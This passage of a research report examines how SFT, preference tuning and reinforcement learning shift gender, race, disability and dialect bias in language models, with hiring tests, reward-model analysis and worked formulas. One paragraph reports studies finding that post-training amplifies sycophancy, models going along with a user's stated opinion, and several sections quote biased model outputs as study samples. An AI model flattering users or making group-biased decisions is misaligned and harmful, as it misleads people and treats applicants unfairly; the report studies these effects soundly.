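| SFT | 2.31 | 1.72 to 3.11 | 70% |
| DPO | 2.77 | 1.65 to 4.65 | 73% |
| RLVR | 3.14 | 2.14 to 4.62 | 76% |

Nearly three quarters of the rise, measured on the logarithmic scale, occurs during SFT. The estimates keep rising during DPO and RLVR, but the intervals overlap so much that these later increases could be due to chance.

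The largest jump, at SFT, is also the hardest to interpret because the base model received a different prompt. Its prompt ended with the opening words of a story for it to continue, while the three later checkpoints shared a prompt that instructed them to write one. Some of the jump may come from this difference in wording, which doesn't affect comparisons between the later checkpoints.

Occupation affected a character's gender far more than training stage did. The odds that a character was female were 8.21 times as high for a secretary as for an artist, and 0.016 times as high for a mechanic as for an artist. If the base model made half of its artists women, these figures imply that about 89% of its secretaries and 2% of its mechanics would be women. After all three training stages, the shares would be 76% for artists, 96% for secretaries and 5% for mechanics.

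The regression assumes that the differences between occupations are the same at every stage, so it can't show whether the stereotypes weakened. The separate rates for each occupation are better evidence, and they show that male-dominated occupations remained the least likely to have a female character. In all but the most male-dominated occupations, the model wrote about women more often than their share of the American workforce would suggest, and this gap widened at each stage.

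When the prompt stated the gender, SFT also changed how varied and how positive the stories were. The base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than its stories about men, by 0.23 standard deviations. SFT increased the variety of the men's stories by 0.99 standard deviations but of the women's by only 0.27, which left the women's stories about half a standard deviation less varied. That gap stayed about the same through DPO and RLVR. SFT also made the stories less positive, women's less than men's. These differences between men and women mostly disappeared when the model chose the gender itself.

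Writing stories is a different task from choosing candidates, because a character needs some gender and making her a woman doesn't deny a man a job. In the hiring test on the larger Olmo model, women's lead stayed between 2.3 and 2.6 points through every stage, while the odds of a female character in the smaller model's stories roughly tripled. The models differ in size, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it gives little reason to think that a model that writes more female characters will also select more women for jobs.

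### What the training examples contain

Wang and colleagues searched Olmo 3's SFT data for a reason why post-training helps women and Black candidates but not disabled ones. They limited the search to the 110,295 safety examples, which teach the model how to handle harmful or sensitive requests. They used language models to label whether each example mentioned gender, race or disability, whether it concerned how people in the group are seen or treated, and whether it included an argument for the group's equal standing. In samples that people checked, at least 98% of the labels were correct overall.

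Disability appeared in 4.6% of the examples, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The differences were larger in the stricter categories. Among examples about how people are treated, 22% fewer mentioned disability than gender, and 33% fewer mentioned disability than race. Among examples that argued for equality, the gaps were 34% and 40%.

This is a correlation across three groups, and any other difference between disability and race or gender could explain it equally well. The law, for example, treats disability differently, since employers may have to make adjustments for a disabled worker as well as ignore the disability when hiring. Wang and colleagues discuss this legal difference as a possible influence on the data.

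The data also only partly fit the hiring results. A shortage of supportive examples could explain why disabled candidates gain less than other groups, but not why they do worse than before. The percentages imply that the two stricter categories contain 10% to 16% more examples about race than about gender, yet post-training increased the advantage for women more than for Black candidates.

The general rise in the weight on qualifications is another difficulty for the data explanation. If the base models' demographic preferences had only grown in proportion to that weight, the log discrimination ratios would be lower than the actual ones by about 0.03 for women, 0.02 for Black candidates and 0.05 for disabled candidates. By this calculation, disabled candidates received the most favourable adjustment even though they had the fewest supportive examples. The calculation assumes that post-training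 first strengthens every existing preference equally, which may be wrong, but the data explanation depends just as heavily on assuming that it doesn't.

The count also leaves out about 95% of the SFT data and all of the earlier reasoning examples. The hiring results come mostly from Llama and Qwen models, whose training data Wang and colleagues could not examine.

Gadhia and colleagues searched the whole SFT dataset for an explanation of the female characters. They found 2,412,130 female words, such as "she", "mother" and "Mrs", and 2,239,724 male ones, a surplus of 7.7%. If the model reproduced that balance, the odds of a female character would be about 1.08 to 1, far too small a difference to explain odds that more than double. Most mentions of the 15 occupations were associated with men, which should have made male characters more likely.

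These counts make a simple explanation unlikely, but the SFT data could still be the cause. The researchers looked for links between gender and occupation only in what users wrote, whereas SFT trains the model to imitate the answers. AI2 took some of those answers from GPT-4.1. If GPT-4.1 usually gave the engineers in its stories women's names, a few thousand such stories could teach Olmo to do the same while barely changing the total number of female words.

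To show that particular examples cause a bias, researchers would have to remove them, or add more, then retrain the model and repeat the test. AI2 has published the data and code needed for this, but both teams' evidence consists of counts.

### What a group label does inside the model

Wang and colleagues also examined how a label affects the model's internal calculations. They took pairs of CVs that both described a white man without a disability, then changed one label on the first CV, such as by saying he has a disability, while keeping the qualifications the same. At each layer, they measured how far this change moved the model towards answering "1" (the first candidate) or "2" (the second). They averaged the result over 1,770 pairs and subtracted the base model's average from the finished model's.

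In the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, post-training barely changed the effect of any label in the early layers, but the changes diverged in the deeper ones. By the last layer, the change was +0.440 for Black, +0.267 for female and −0.083 for disabled. Averaged over all layers, the effects of all three labels shifted in the candidate's favour, by 0.184 for race, 0.094 for gender and 0.049 for disability. The shift was also least favourable for disability in the smaller Olmo 3 and in Qwen2.5 72B.

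Only the label changed, so the label must have caused the difference in the model's calculations, but the experiment doesn't show why training gave the label that effect. At the last layer, the measurement is almost the same as the model's preference for "1" over "2", so a negative value for disability adds little to the hiring result. Measurements at earlier layers help show where in the network the effect builds up. The comparison uses only the base and finished models, so it can't attribute the effect to SFT, DPO or RLVR.

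### Biases that begin in the original text

Post-training can bring out associations that the base model already had, so a model may have learned a bias at an earlier stage than the one where it becomes visible.

In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues compared the first Olmo model's output with its training text. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled up to 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations, and homemaker had the strongest association with women, at 84.8%. They then generated over three million short texts with the base model and two later checkpoints.

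The base model's associations closely followed those in the training text, though women appeared slightly less often in its output. SFT and DPO raised the share of women, but the occupational stereotypes remained. This matches the pattern in Gadhia and colleagues' stories, except that the base version of Olmo 3 already overrepresented women relative to their share of the workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations studied. AI2 had changed the training text in the meantime, and the prompts were also different, so it isn't clear which of these changes accounts for the difference.

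The match between stereotypes in the training text and in the model's answers is again a correlation. The model probably learned the stereotypes from that text, but the researchers did not train a model on altered text to check.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separate the two sources better in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two base models, the first Olmo and Google's T5, on each of two SFT datasets. They repeated every combination three times with different random settings, then scored the models on 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. Models that share a dataset should have similar biases if the biases come from the SFT data, while models that share a base should if the biases come from the base model.

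The results fit the second prediction better. On a measure of how well groups separate, from 0 (hardly at all) to 1 (completely), the models scored 0.104 when grouped by base model and 0.028 when grouped by SFT data. Both scores are low, so neither source determines a model's biases on its own. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned showed the same pattern.

SFT brought out belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, but the base model largely determined the bias's direction. On one test, scored from −1 to 1, both base models were close to zero. After SFT on their usual datasets, Olmo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most of the Olmo models still had negative scores and most of the T5 models still had positive ones.

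*Sycophancy*, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion, seems to develop in a similar way. According to *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), base models almost never followed such cues, but their internal calculations contained a faint trace of the tendency. Post-training made the trace three to five times stronger and caused it to affect the answers. The study acknowledges that post-training may simply make models more responsive to everything in the prompt, an objection that also applies to hiring.

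Neither experiment tested hiring. Olmo and T5 differ in design and size as well as training text, so some of what Itzhak and colleagues attribute to the text could come from design or size. They also used a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it adjusts a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, which may have left more of the base model's behaviour in place.

When they fine-tuned each model again on its usual type of data and averaged three runs, the bias scores correlated only moderately with those of the original fine-tuned model, at 0.49 for Olmo and 0.59 for T5. The less compute-intensive method they used probably accounts for some of the difference, but chance in training also affected the scores. AI2's published Olmo 3 checkpoints come from a single sequence of training, so another run on the same data might produce an age penalty noticeably larger or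 smaller than nine points.

Swapping SFT datasets between base models and then running a hiring test would show how much of the demographic penalty a developer could remove by changing the SFT data. If the penalty followed the dataset, the developer could look for the examples responsible. If it stayed with the base model, different SFT data might weaken it, but the developer would probably also have to change the pretraining text or train against the bias directly.

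## How preference tuning passes on sensitivity to group membership

DPO hardly changed how Olmo 3 treated different groups, perhaps because AI2's preference pairs mostly taught general competence. Preference tuning can have a larger effect when the scores used in training depend on whom the prompt is about. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a nearly neutral model against a reward model and found that it became both more helpful and more biased. This results from how the training methods use scores.

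### From comparisons to scores

Let r(x, y) be the score that a reward model gives to answer y under prompt x. Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians, which assumes that a rater's choice between answers a and b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(rater prefers a to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. If a is the answer that the rater actually preferred, the Bradley-Terry loss for that comparison is:

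loss = −log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b))

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model's score for a is one point higher than its score for b, and 1.31 if it is one point lower. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all comparisons.

The next step is to adjust the language model. Let π(y | x) be the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y | x) the same probability before preference tuning. Developers want high scores, but they also penalise the model for moving far from π₀, because the reward model is reliable only for answers like those it has learned from. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. (It has nothing to do with the β that stood for the log discrimination ratio.) Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution to this problem:

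π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers to x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) ÷ π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is very hard to calculate, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

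loss = −log σ(β log [π(a | x) ÷ π₀(a | x)] − β log [π(b | x) ÷ π₀(b | x)])

Before tuning, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. With β at 0.1, doubling the preferred answer's probability and halving the other's reduces the loss to 0.626.

GRPO needs a score for every answer, from a reward model or an automatic check. The language model writes a group of G answers to one prompt, which receive scores r₁ to r_G. The formula in *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, then standardises each score within the group:

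A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

A_i is the advantage of answer i. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable. It also limits the size of each step and penalises the model for moving far from where it started. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages larger when the answers in a group score almost the same, because the standard deviation is then small.

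### Two prompts that differ only in gender

Suppose one user asks how her brother should prepare for an interview for head of engineering, and another asks the same about her sister. The model writes two answers to each prompt, one with a plan for practising technical questions and one with reassurance about confidence. The table shows three ways a reward model might score them, with the plan's score first in each cell.

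| Reward model | Scores, brother | Advantages, brother | Scores, sister | Advantages, sister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.24 to every answer about a brother | 3.24, 1.24 | +1, −1 | 3.00, 1.00 | +1, −1 |
| Ranks the answers differently | 3.00, 1.00 | +1, −1 | 1.00, 3.00 | −1, +1 |
| Ranks them differently by a small margin | 2.05, 1.95 | +1, −1 | 1.95, 2.05 | −1, +1 |

In the top row, the bonus for brothers has no effect on training. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of the answers to the same prompt, which includes the bonus, and the Bradley-Terry and DPO losses use only differences between those answers. Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that two reward functions imply the same preferences between answers and the same best language model if they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt.

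Tuning does change the model in the middle row. Suppose the model initially gives each answer half of the time, and β is 1. By the solution above, tuning would raise the share of plans to 88% for brothers and cut it to 12% for sisters. In the top row, both would get a plan 88% of the time.

Comparing only average scores would mislead an auditor. In the middle row, the average is 2 under both prompts, so the auditor would find nothing wrong. In the top row, the auditor would report a bias even though the tuned model treats brothers and sisters alike.

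The bottom row shows how GRPO can amplify a small preference. A lead of 0.1 should move the model only from 50% to about 52%, but GRPO computes the same advantages as for a lead of 2. Real groups contain more answers, and larger differences between them in accuracy, length and much else can outweigh a small preference about gender. But those differences vary from prompt to prompt, while the preference can favour the same gender each time.

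### Reinforcement learning from a neutral start

Demir and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to a small base model, Qwen3-4B, using 10,000 prompts from conversations that never mentioned a person. They chose these prompts so that SFT would add as little group bias as possible. The resulting model was close to neutral but not very helpful.

They also built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in race (Black or white) or gender, mostly from public collections of ordinary and medical questions. GPT-5.6 Sol sorted the pairs by whether the difference should matter. It should matter for a request to list notable female or male filmmakers, but not for cooking instructions. For advice before a blind date, it could reasonably matter or not. In 1,737 pairs, a model should give both people equivalent answers.

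The main runs used only these 1,737 pairs. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 answers, and GRPO trained it towards those scored highest by a reward model from Skywork, whose reward models are open and widely used. Training lasted 1,000 steps, and the researchers tested the model every 100 steps on prompts it had not trained on.

One of the tests was DiscrimEval, a set of yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, which Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023. Demir and colleagues used 70 of its scenarios. Each appeared in four versions, about a Black or white man or woman aged 30. They calculated the log-odds of a "yes" for each version and then the average difference between groups:

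log-odds = log P(yes) − log P(no)

race gap = average log-odds for Black people − average log-odds for white people

gender gap = average log-odds for women − average log-odds for men

A model that approved 80% of Black applicants and 75% of otherwise identical white applicants would have a race gap of about 0.29.

Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful, as measured by the reward model's scores on prompts that mentioned no people. It also widened the DiscrimEval gap and made the model worse at recognising when a question called for equal treatment. Of the five training methods in the experiment, GRPO ended with the widest gap and the lowest accuracy.

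The written answers also changed. When asked how to help a white grandmother find a Medicare plan, the GRPO-trained model gave general guidance, but for a Black grandmother it recommended "culturally competent, patient-centered support" and a search for Black Medicare navigators. When asked about the education of a typical female chef, it added that women excel in areas such as plant-based cooking. Three other language models judged whether the advice, tone and assumed ability would have been the same for another group, and whether the answer made needless remarks about group membership. GRPO lowered all four scores. The judges agreed only modestly beyond chance (0.26 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), so the averages are more reliable than any single rating.

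The training prompts were general requests, yet the model's yes/no decisions also changed. Sensitivity to group membership can therefore spread from advice to decisions, so the experiment is relevant to hiring even though it did not test the model on CVs.

As in the hiring tests on base models, the gap may have widened partly because the model became more decisive, and DiscrimEval alone cannot rule this out. Every training prompt also named a race or gender, which is rare in ordinary post-training. The gap still grew when Demir and colleagues added prompts in which group membership matters and prompts that mention nobody. The experiment used one small model and one reward model, so the size of the effect could be quite different with others.

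Another test, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes called BBQ, did not detect the problem. The GRPO-trained model scored better on BBQ than the model it started from.

### How the reward model scores the same answer

To test whether group membership affects the reward model's scores, the researchers took answers from the model before GRPO and scored each under both versions of its prompt. They used only answers with no words that would have to change between versions, so the text was identical. A positive number in the table means a higher score under the white or male prompt.

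| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference | 0.243 | 0.236 |
| Share of comparisons that the white or male prompt won | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Average difference, answers written for the white or male prompt | 0.331 | 0.379 |
| Average difference, answers written for the Black or female prompt | 0.153 | 0.088 |

The last two rows allow a split into the two effects in the example of the brother and sister. For gender:

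constant preference for male prompts = (0.379 + 0.088) ÷ 2 = 0.23

bonus for an answer under its own prompt = (0.379 − 0.088) ÷ 2 = 0.15

For race, the figures are 0.24 and 0.09. GRPO removes the constant preference, which is the larger effect, but the bonus remains because it changes which answers score best under each prompt. An answer to a question about a woman scores slightly better, relative to other answers, when the reward model's input also shows that the question is about a woman. GRPO therefore rewards the model for writing different answers for men and women.

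The bonus was there at the start, when the model's answers for the two groups were still very similar. After ordinary GRPO, the two sets differed greatly. Answers written for one group scored clearly higher under that group's prompt than answers written for the other, even after the researchers swapped words such as "she" and "he".

This makes the reward model a plausible cause of the bias, but Demir and colleagues did not repeat the training with a reward model that ignores group membership. The closest they came was their tests of remedies, which kept the same starting model, prompts and reward model and changed only how training used the reward model's scores.

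### Comparing answers under the same prompt

One possible remedy, which Demir and colleagues tried, is to make the average score equal for the two prompts in a pair. The example shows two ways this can fail. If the model gives brothers and sisters the same answers but the reward model adds 0.24 for brothers, the averages differ and training changes a model that was already fair. If the model gives every brother a plan and every sister reassurance, and the reward model rewards this, both averages are 3 and training does not correct the difference in treatment.

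Their main remedy, Transformed Reward Expectation Matching, compares both sets of answers under the same prompt. Let x be the prompt about the sister, x′ the prompt about the brother, and y and y′ the model's answers to them. A fixed set of rules, τ, rewrites an answer for the other person by swapping words such as "she" and "he". Training then tries to reduce:

loss = ½ [mean r(x, y) − mean r(x, τ(y′))]² + ½ [mean r(x′, y′) − mean r(x′, τ(y))]²

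The first half compares how the brother's and sister's answers score as replies to the sister's prompt, and the second half does the same for the brother's prompt. Any constant that the reward model adds for brothers cancels, because both scores in each bracket are for the same prompt. For a model that gives all the plans to brothers and all the reassurance to sisters, each bracket is 3 − 1 = 2 and the loss is 4.

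GRPO can use this only if it becomes a score for each answer. The remedy therefore adds a correction to the usual advantage, with a weight of α = 0.1. Suppose the model has drifted partway, so that of four answers for the sister, three are reassuring and one is a plan, while the brother gets three plans and one reassuring answer. The sister's plan scores 1 in a group with a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87, so its advantage is −1.73. The correction has two parts:

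- Under the sister's prompt, her other three answers average 3 and the brother's answers average 1.5, a gap of 1.5. The plan scores 2 points below her other answers, so it would help to close the gap and earns 1.5 × 2 = 3.
- Under the brother's prompt, his answers average 2.5 and the sister's other three average 1, again a gap of 1.5. The plan scores 2 points above those three, so it earns another 3.

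corrected advantage = −1.73 + 0.1 × (3 + 3) = −1.13

The plan still loses ground, only more slowly.

The experiment had much the same outcome. The model trained with this remedy was about as helpful as the one trained with ordinary GRPO, and its written answers scored higher for treating groups alike than those from any other method. But its DiscrimEval gap grew, as it did under every remedy. The differences between the answers for each group grew too. The bonus for an answer under its own prompt was about 0.1 at the start, and the corresponding difference after training with the remedy was between 0.41 and 0.97, depending on the group. This comparison is rough because the starting figure covers only answers without gendered or racial words.

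Raising α to 0.2 narrowed the DiscrimEval gap further, but it made the model less helpful and lowered both its accuracy on questions that call for equal treatment and its scores for written answers. When the researchers trained on the broader mix of prompts and applied the remedy only where group membership should not matter, the gap was the same as under ordinary GRPO. The remedy improved written answers with this mix too, but by this measure it would not have helped an employer that asks a model for a yes or no.

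Two simpler methods failed. One of them, Response Matching, penalises the model when its probabilities for the next token differ between the two prompts. It did well on tests with fixed answers, but in longer texts the small differences it permitted added up and the answers diverged. A model trained this way described a change management job in general terms for a man, but as largely about gender inclusion for a woman. This fault is serious in a chatbot, but perhaps less so in a system that only has to answer "1" or "2".

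Reward Symmetrization scores each answer under both prompts and trains on the average. An answer that scores 10 under one prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, so it beats an answer that scores 5 under both. The model trained this way often added whole paragraphs about the person's race or gender.

### Other reward models have other biases

The Skywork results do not describe reward models in general. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained their own reward models from seven base models and several public preference datasets. They put a short self-description, such as "I am a woman.", at the start of an answer. Unlike the Skywork test, this changed only the answer, not the question.

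In one test, researchers trained Llama 2 7B on a Reddit legal advice forum, where readers' votes show which replies they preferred. They then gave the model pairs of answers that differed only in the self-description. The model preferred answers with "I am a woman" to those with "I am a man" about 90% of the time, and to those with no self-description 98.8% of the time. It preferred "I am black" to "I am white" about 79% of the time.

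The self-description could outweigh the quality of the advice. The reward model normally agreed with readers 79% of the time about which of two replies was better. This fell to about 61% when only the worse reply began with "I am a woman." On a human resources forum, starting the better reply with "I am a man." and the worse one with "I am a woman." cut agreement to 47%, slightly below chance.

Kumar and colleagues traced the pattern mainly to the preference data. Before this training, each base model had its own ranking of the self-descriptions. The reward models trained on the Reddit data all favoured women, and most favoured Black over white. Those trained on a collection from Anthropic, in which language models wrote the answers, usually favoured no self-description and tended to favour white over Black.

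This kind of preference does not cancel within a prompt, because it favours one answer over another to the same question. But tuning on it would most directly train a language model to describe itself as a woman, which has little to do with how the model judges women. Kumar and colleagues did not use their reward models to tune a language model, so they could not check whether the preference carries over to the tuned model.

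Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 existing models, 16 of them purpose-built reward models. One test used pairs of sentences about people at work that differed only in pronouns. An older Skywork model scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, while two other leading reward models scored the female version higher in 60% and 65%. Of the 16 purpose-built reward models, six leaned male, four leaned female and six showed no clear preference. The Skywork model's figure fell from 73% to 61% when the prompt included an explicit instruction to complete the text.

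The 16 reward models gave more similar results on stereotypes. When they scored possible continuations of a sentence, 12 gave higher scores to the one that fitted a gender stereotype, and none gave higher scores to the one that went against it. For race, seven favoured the stereotype and seven favoured the opposite. The seven that went against racial stereotypes were the highest-ranked on a standard test of reward models, but a high rank did not predict less gender bias.

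Ghazaryan and Dönmez suggest that a reward model's preference for one gender depends largely on the individual training run. If so, two developers who use similar methods could push their language models toward favouring different genders. That would fit Bone and colleagues' results, in which post-training widened women's lead in some models and narrowed it in others.

### What happens when the preference labels are biased

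None of these tests shows how much of a known bias in the preferences reaches the finished model. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, measured this by adding the bias themselves. (Gaebler also led the audit of applications for teaching jobs.)

Each prompt described a person and two vacancies, one in an occupation where at least 90% of workers are women and one where at most 10% are. The model had to recommend one. Every description appeared once with a woman's name and pronouns and once with a man's. The researchers measured how often the model recommended the job that fitted the gender stereotype. This rate would be 50% if the name and pronouns had no effect on the recommendations.

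The experiment had four steps:

1. A language model ranked the two possible recommendations for each of 400 prompts, using the published constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models as the standard. Between 52% and 58% of its preferences already fitted the stereotype, depending on the model.
2. The researchers took the preferences that went against the stereotype and flipped each one with probability q, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. If 55% fitted at the start, a q of 0.4 would raise that to about 73%, and a q of 1 makes it 100%.
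3. They trained five existing reward models further on these labels, with the Bradley-Terry loss. Each then chose the better recommendation for 2,000 new prompts.
4. They fine-tuned the language model on the chosen answers and tested it on 200 new cases.

Flipping every label teaches a reward model to prefer one job when the prompt describes a woman and the other when it describes a man. This deliberately produces the same kind of reversal as in the ranking of the plan and the reassurance. The constant preference for one group's prompts has no effect here, because the reward model only chooses between two answers to the same prompt.

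The bias passed through both stages of training. As q rose, the tuned models recommended the stereotypical job substantially more often, with similar results for all three language models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B). They also became more stereotyped when suggesting films to a friend, more often choosing whichever of two films people of the friend's gender tend to rate more highly. This training included no films, so the models had learned something broader than which jobs go with which names.

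Gaebler and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different kind of reward model, which adds up scores on 89 written criteria. One criterion measures whether the answer would change with the person's group, but none measures which group benefits. This reward model could therefore learn very little from the flipped labels about which jobs to give women, and the models tuned with it hardly changed as q rose. The comparison was not quite even, because the researchers also fitted the criteria to unflipped rankings from three other tasks, while the other reward models were trained only on job recommendations.

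The language models learned by imitating the chosen answers, as in SFT, rather than through DPO or GRPO. The experiment shows that biased preferences can reach a model through a reward model's choices, but not how strong the effect would be with the usual methods. Each setting had only one training run. The artificial bias matched people to stereotypical jobs, so a model could learn it perfectly and still recommend women for as many jobs as men.

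### Favouring male prompts without favouring men

It is tempting to conclude from the Skywork scores that a model trained with that reward model will prefer white and male applicants, but a higher score for a prompt is not a higher score for the person in it. Suppose a model must say whether to interview an applicant, and the reward model gives these scores:

| | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" | Lead of "yes" | Share of "yes" after tuning |
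|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man's application | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Woman's application | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 73% |

The reward model gives both answers higher scores when the applicant is a man. But it scores "yes" above "no" by a wider margin when the applicant is a woman, so the tuned model recommends interviewing women more often. The last column assumes that the model answers "yes" half of the time before tuning and that β is 1.

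When a model compares two applicants, the reward model's tendency to score male prompts higher matters even less, because both names are in the same prompt. The effect of tuning depends only on whether the answer "1" scores higher than the answer "2", and that depends on how raters, or the models used in their place, rated similar answers. If they gave higher ratings to answers that supported women, tuning could favour women even if the reward model scores male prompts higher.

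The DiscrimEval results may show such a reversal. Demir and colleagues define the gap as Black minus white and female minus male, and they treat lower values as smaller differences. Unless they dropped the signs, the gaps must be positive. GRPO would then have made the model more inclined to say yes to Black people and women, while its reward model gave higher scores to white and male prompts. This is only an inference, because they do not comment on the direction.

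All 20 post-trained models that Wang and colleagues tested also favour women, and all but two favour Black candidates. But the models' developers may have used different reward models and preference data, so these results can't show how training with Skywork affects hiring decisions.

The constant preference for white and male prompts could still do harm if a developer compares scores across prompts. Some developers use a reward model to filter training examples, for instance by keeping every answer that scores above a fixed threshold. An extra 0.24 points for the white or male version would then let in more examples about white people and men. Keeping only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt would avoid this.

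A developer who wants to know which way a reward model pushes hiring decisions can score both answers to both versions of an application and calculate:

push towards women = [r(woman, yes) − r(woman, no)] − [r(man, yes) − r(man, no)]

In the example, this is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 in women's favour, whereas comparing average scores would have suggested a bias towards men. The calculation predicts how training affects decisions like these. It is less reliable when the preference data contain no hiring decisions, because any bias then has to spread from other tasks, as it did from jobs to films.

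## Dialect, hobbies and other indirect signals

An applicant's writing style, languages and hobbies can suggest race or sex even when the application states neither. The before-and-after tests of post-training used stated attributes, names and graduation dates, so they don't show whether training also changes how models respond to these clues. Experiments on dialect suggest it often doesn't. Models that slightly favour Black names can still strongly penalise the way some Black Americans speak.

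### Dialect before and after human feedback

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar. For example, a speaker might say that bad dreams "be feelin too real", where standard American English has "feel too real". In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) used 2,019 tweets in this dialect and a standard English translation of each. They put each text into an unfinished sentence about the kind of person who would say it, then compared the probabilities a model gave to possible next words. The prompts never mentioned race. They tested 12 versions of five now-old models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

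The models linked standard English with jobs such as professor and economist, and African American English with jobs such as cook and guard. Jobs more strongly linked with African American English tended to be less prestigious, though the strength of the link explained only about 19% of the variation in prestige. In imaginary trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and with error-filled text suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

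*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, a 2024 preprint by Hofmann and colleagues, examines the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with GPT-3.5. It lists the adjectives that each model linked most strongly with Black people. When the prompt named the group, GPT-3's list included "aggressive" and "lazy", while GPT-3.5's included "brilliant" and "passionate". When only the dialect suggested race, GPT-3's list included "dirty" and "stupid", and GPT-3.5's still included "dirty" and "lazy".

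On a scale where zero means no link with stereotypes, the score for the named group fell from 0.135 in GPT-3 to −0.119 in GPT-3.5, which was trained with human feedback. The score for the dialect rose from 0.153 to 0.187, a difference that could easily be chance. The paper's discussion describes covert prejudice as stronger in models trained with human feedback, but this comparison supports only the weaker conclusion that feedback left it in place. The two models are also separate releases, so they may differ in other relevant ways.

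### Names and dialect in newer models

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) found a similar contrast in 19 post-trained models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one experiment, the models answered yes/no questions about people in short biographies that differed only in the first name. In another, they read 15 self-introductions, each written in both standard and African American English with the same content.

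All 19 models rated people with Black names as hireable more often than people with white names, by 3.1 percentage points on average. But all 19 rated speakers of African American English as hireable less often than speakers of standard English, by 30.5 points.

Even the advantage for Black names was limited to some questions, and people with those names were 6.0 points less likely to get a "yes" for self-discipline. An employer that adds up a model's ratings of separate traits could therefore disadvantage applicants whom the model would favour if asked directly about hiring.

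The dialect figure probably overstates the penalty most applicants face. Few people write a CV in dialect, so the penalty matters more where an employer screens written interview answers or, as Hofmann and colleagues suggest, social media posts. Törnberg also created the dialect texts by applying a list of grammatical features, which may have given them more dialect features than ordinary writing has. He compared them only with standard English, so part of the gap could be a penalty for informal writing of any kind. However, 19 models from nine developers agreed on the direction, which is unlikely to be chance.

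Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected for names because a lower score for Lakisha than for Emily is easy to spot, whereas few people check for dialect bias. This is plausible, but he did not test base models. Bone and colleagues did, and post-training clearly changed the treatment of Black names in only a few of the ten models they tested.

### Whether the model treats the prompt as being about race

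Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. Post-training cut the model's agreement with statements linking "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons from 49.6% to 8.1%. But when the model had to match the words itself, for example by pairing "black" and "white" with "wallet" and "revolver", post-training raised the share of answers that put the unfavourable word with "black" from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would be neutral. When they replaced the two colour words with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the post-trained model's figure was only 38.5%.

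The researchers argue that post-training teaches a model to avoid stereotypes when it recognises that a prompt is about race, but that the post-trained model treated "black" in the matching task as a colour. When they tested this on the smaller Llama 3 8B by replacing its internal representation of the two words with one taken from a phrase about race, the share of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

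If the model reads "black" as a colour, pairing it with "awful" may reflect English idiom more than any association with Black people. The experiment still shows that post-training can change answers to an explicit question about race without changing related answers in the same way. Bias based on dialect could remain after post-training for a similar reason.

If so, telling the model which dialect it is reading might help. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* by having three older models rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. When the models rated each tweet alone, labelling the dialect had mixed effects. When they rated both versions together, the label widened the gap in two of the three models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. However, the label named the dialect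 and not the speaker's race, so it may not have prompted the caution that a direct question about Black people does.

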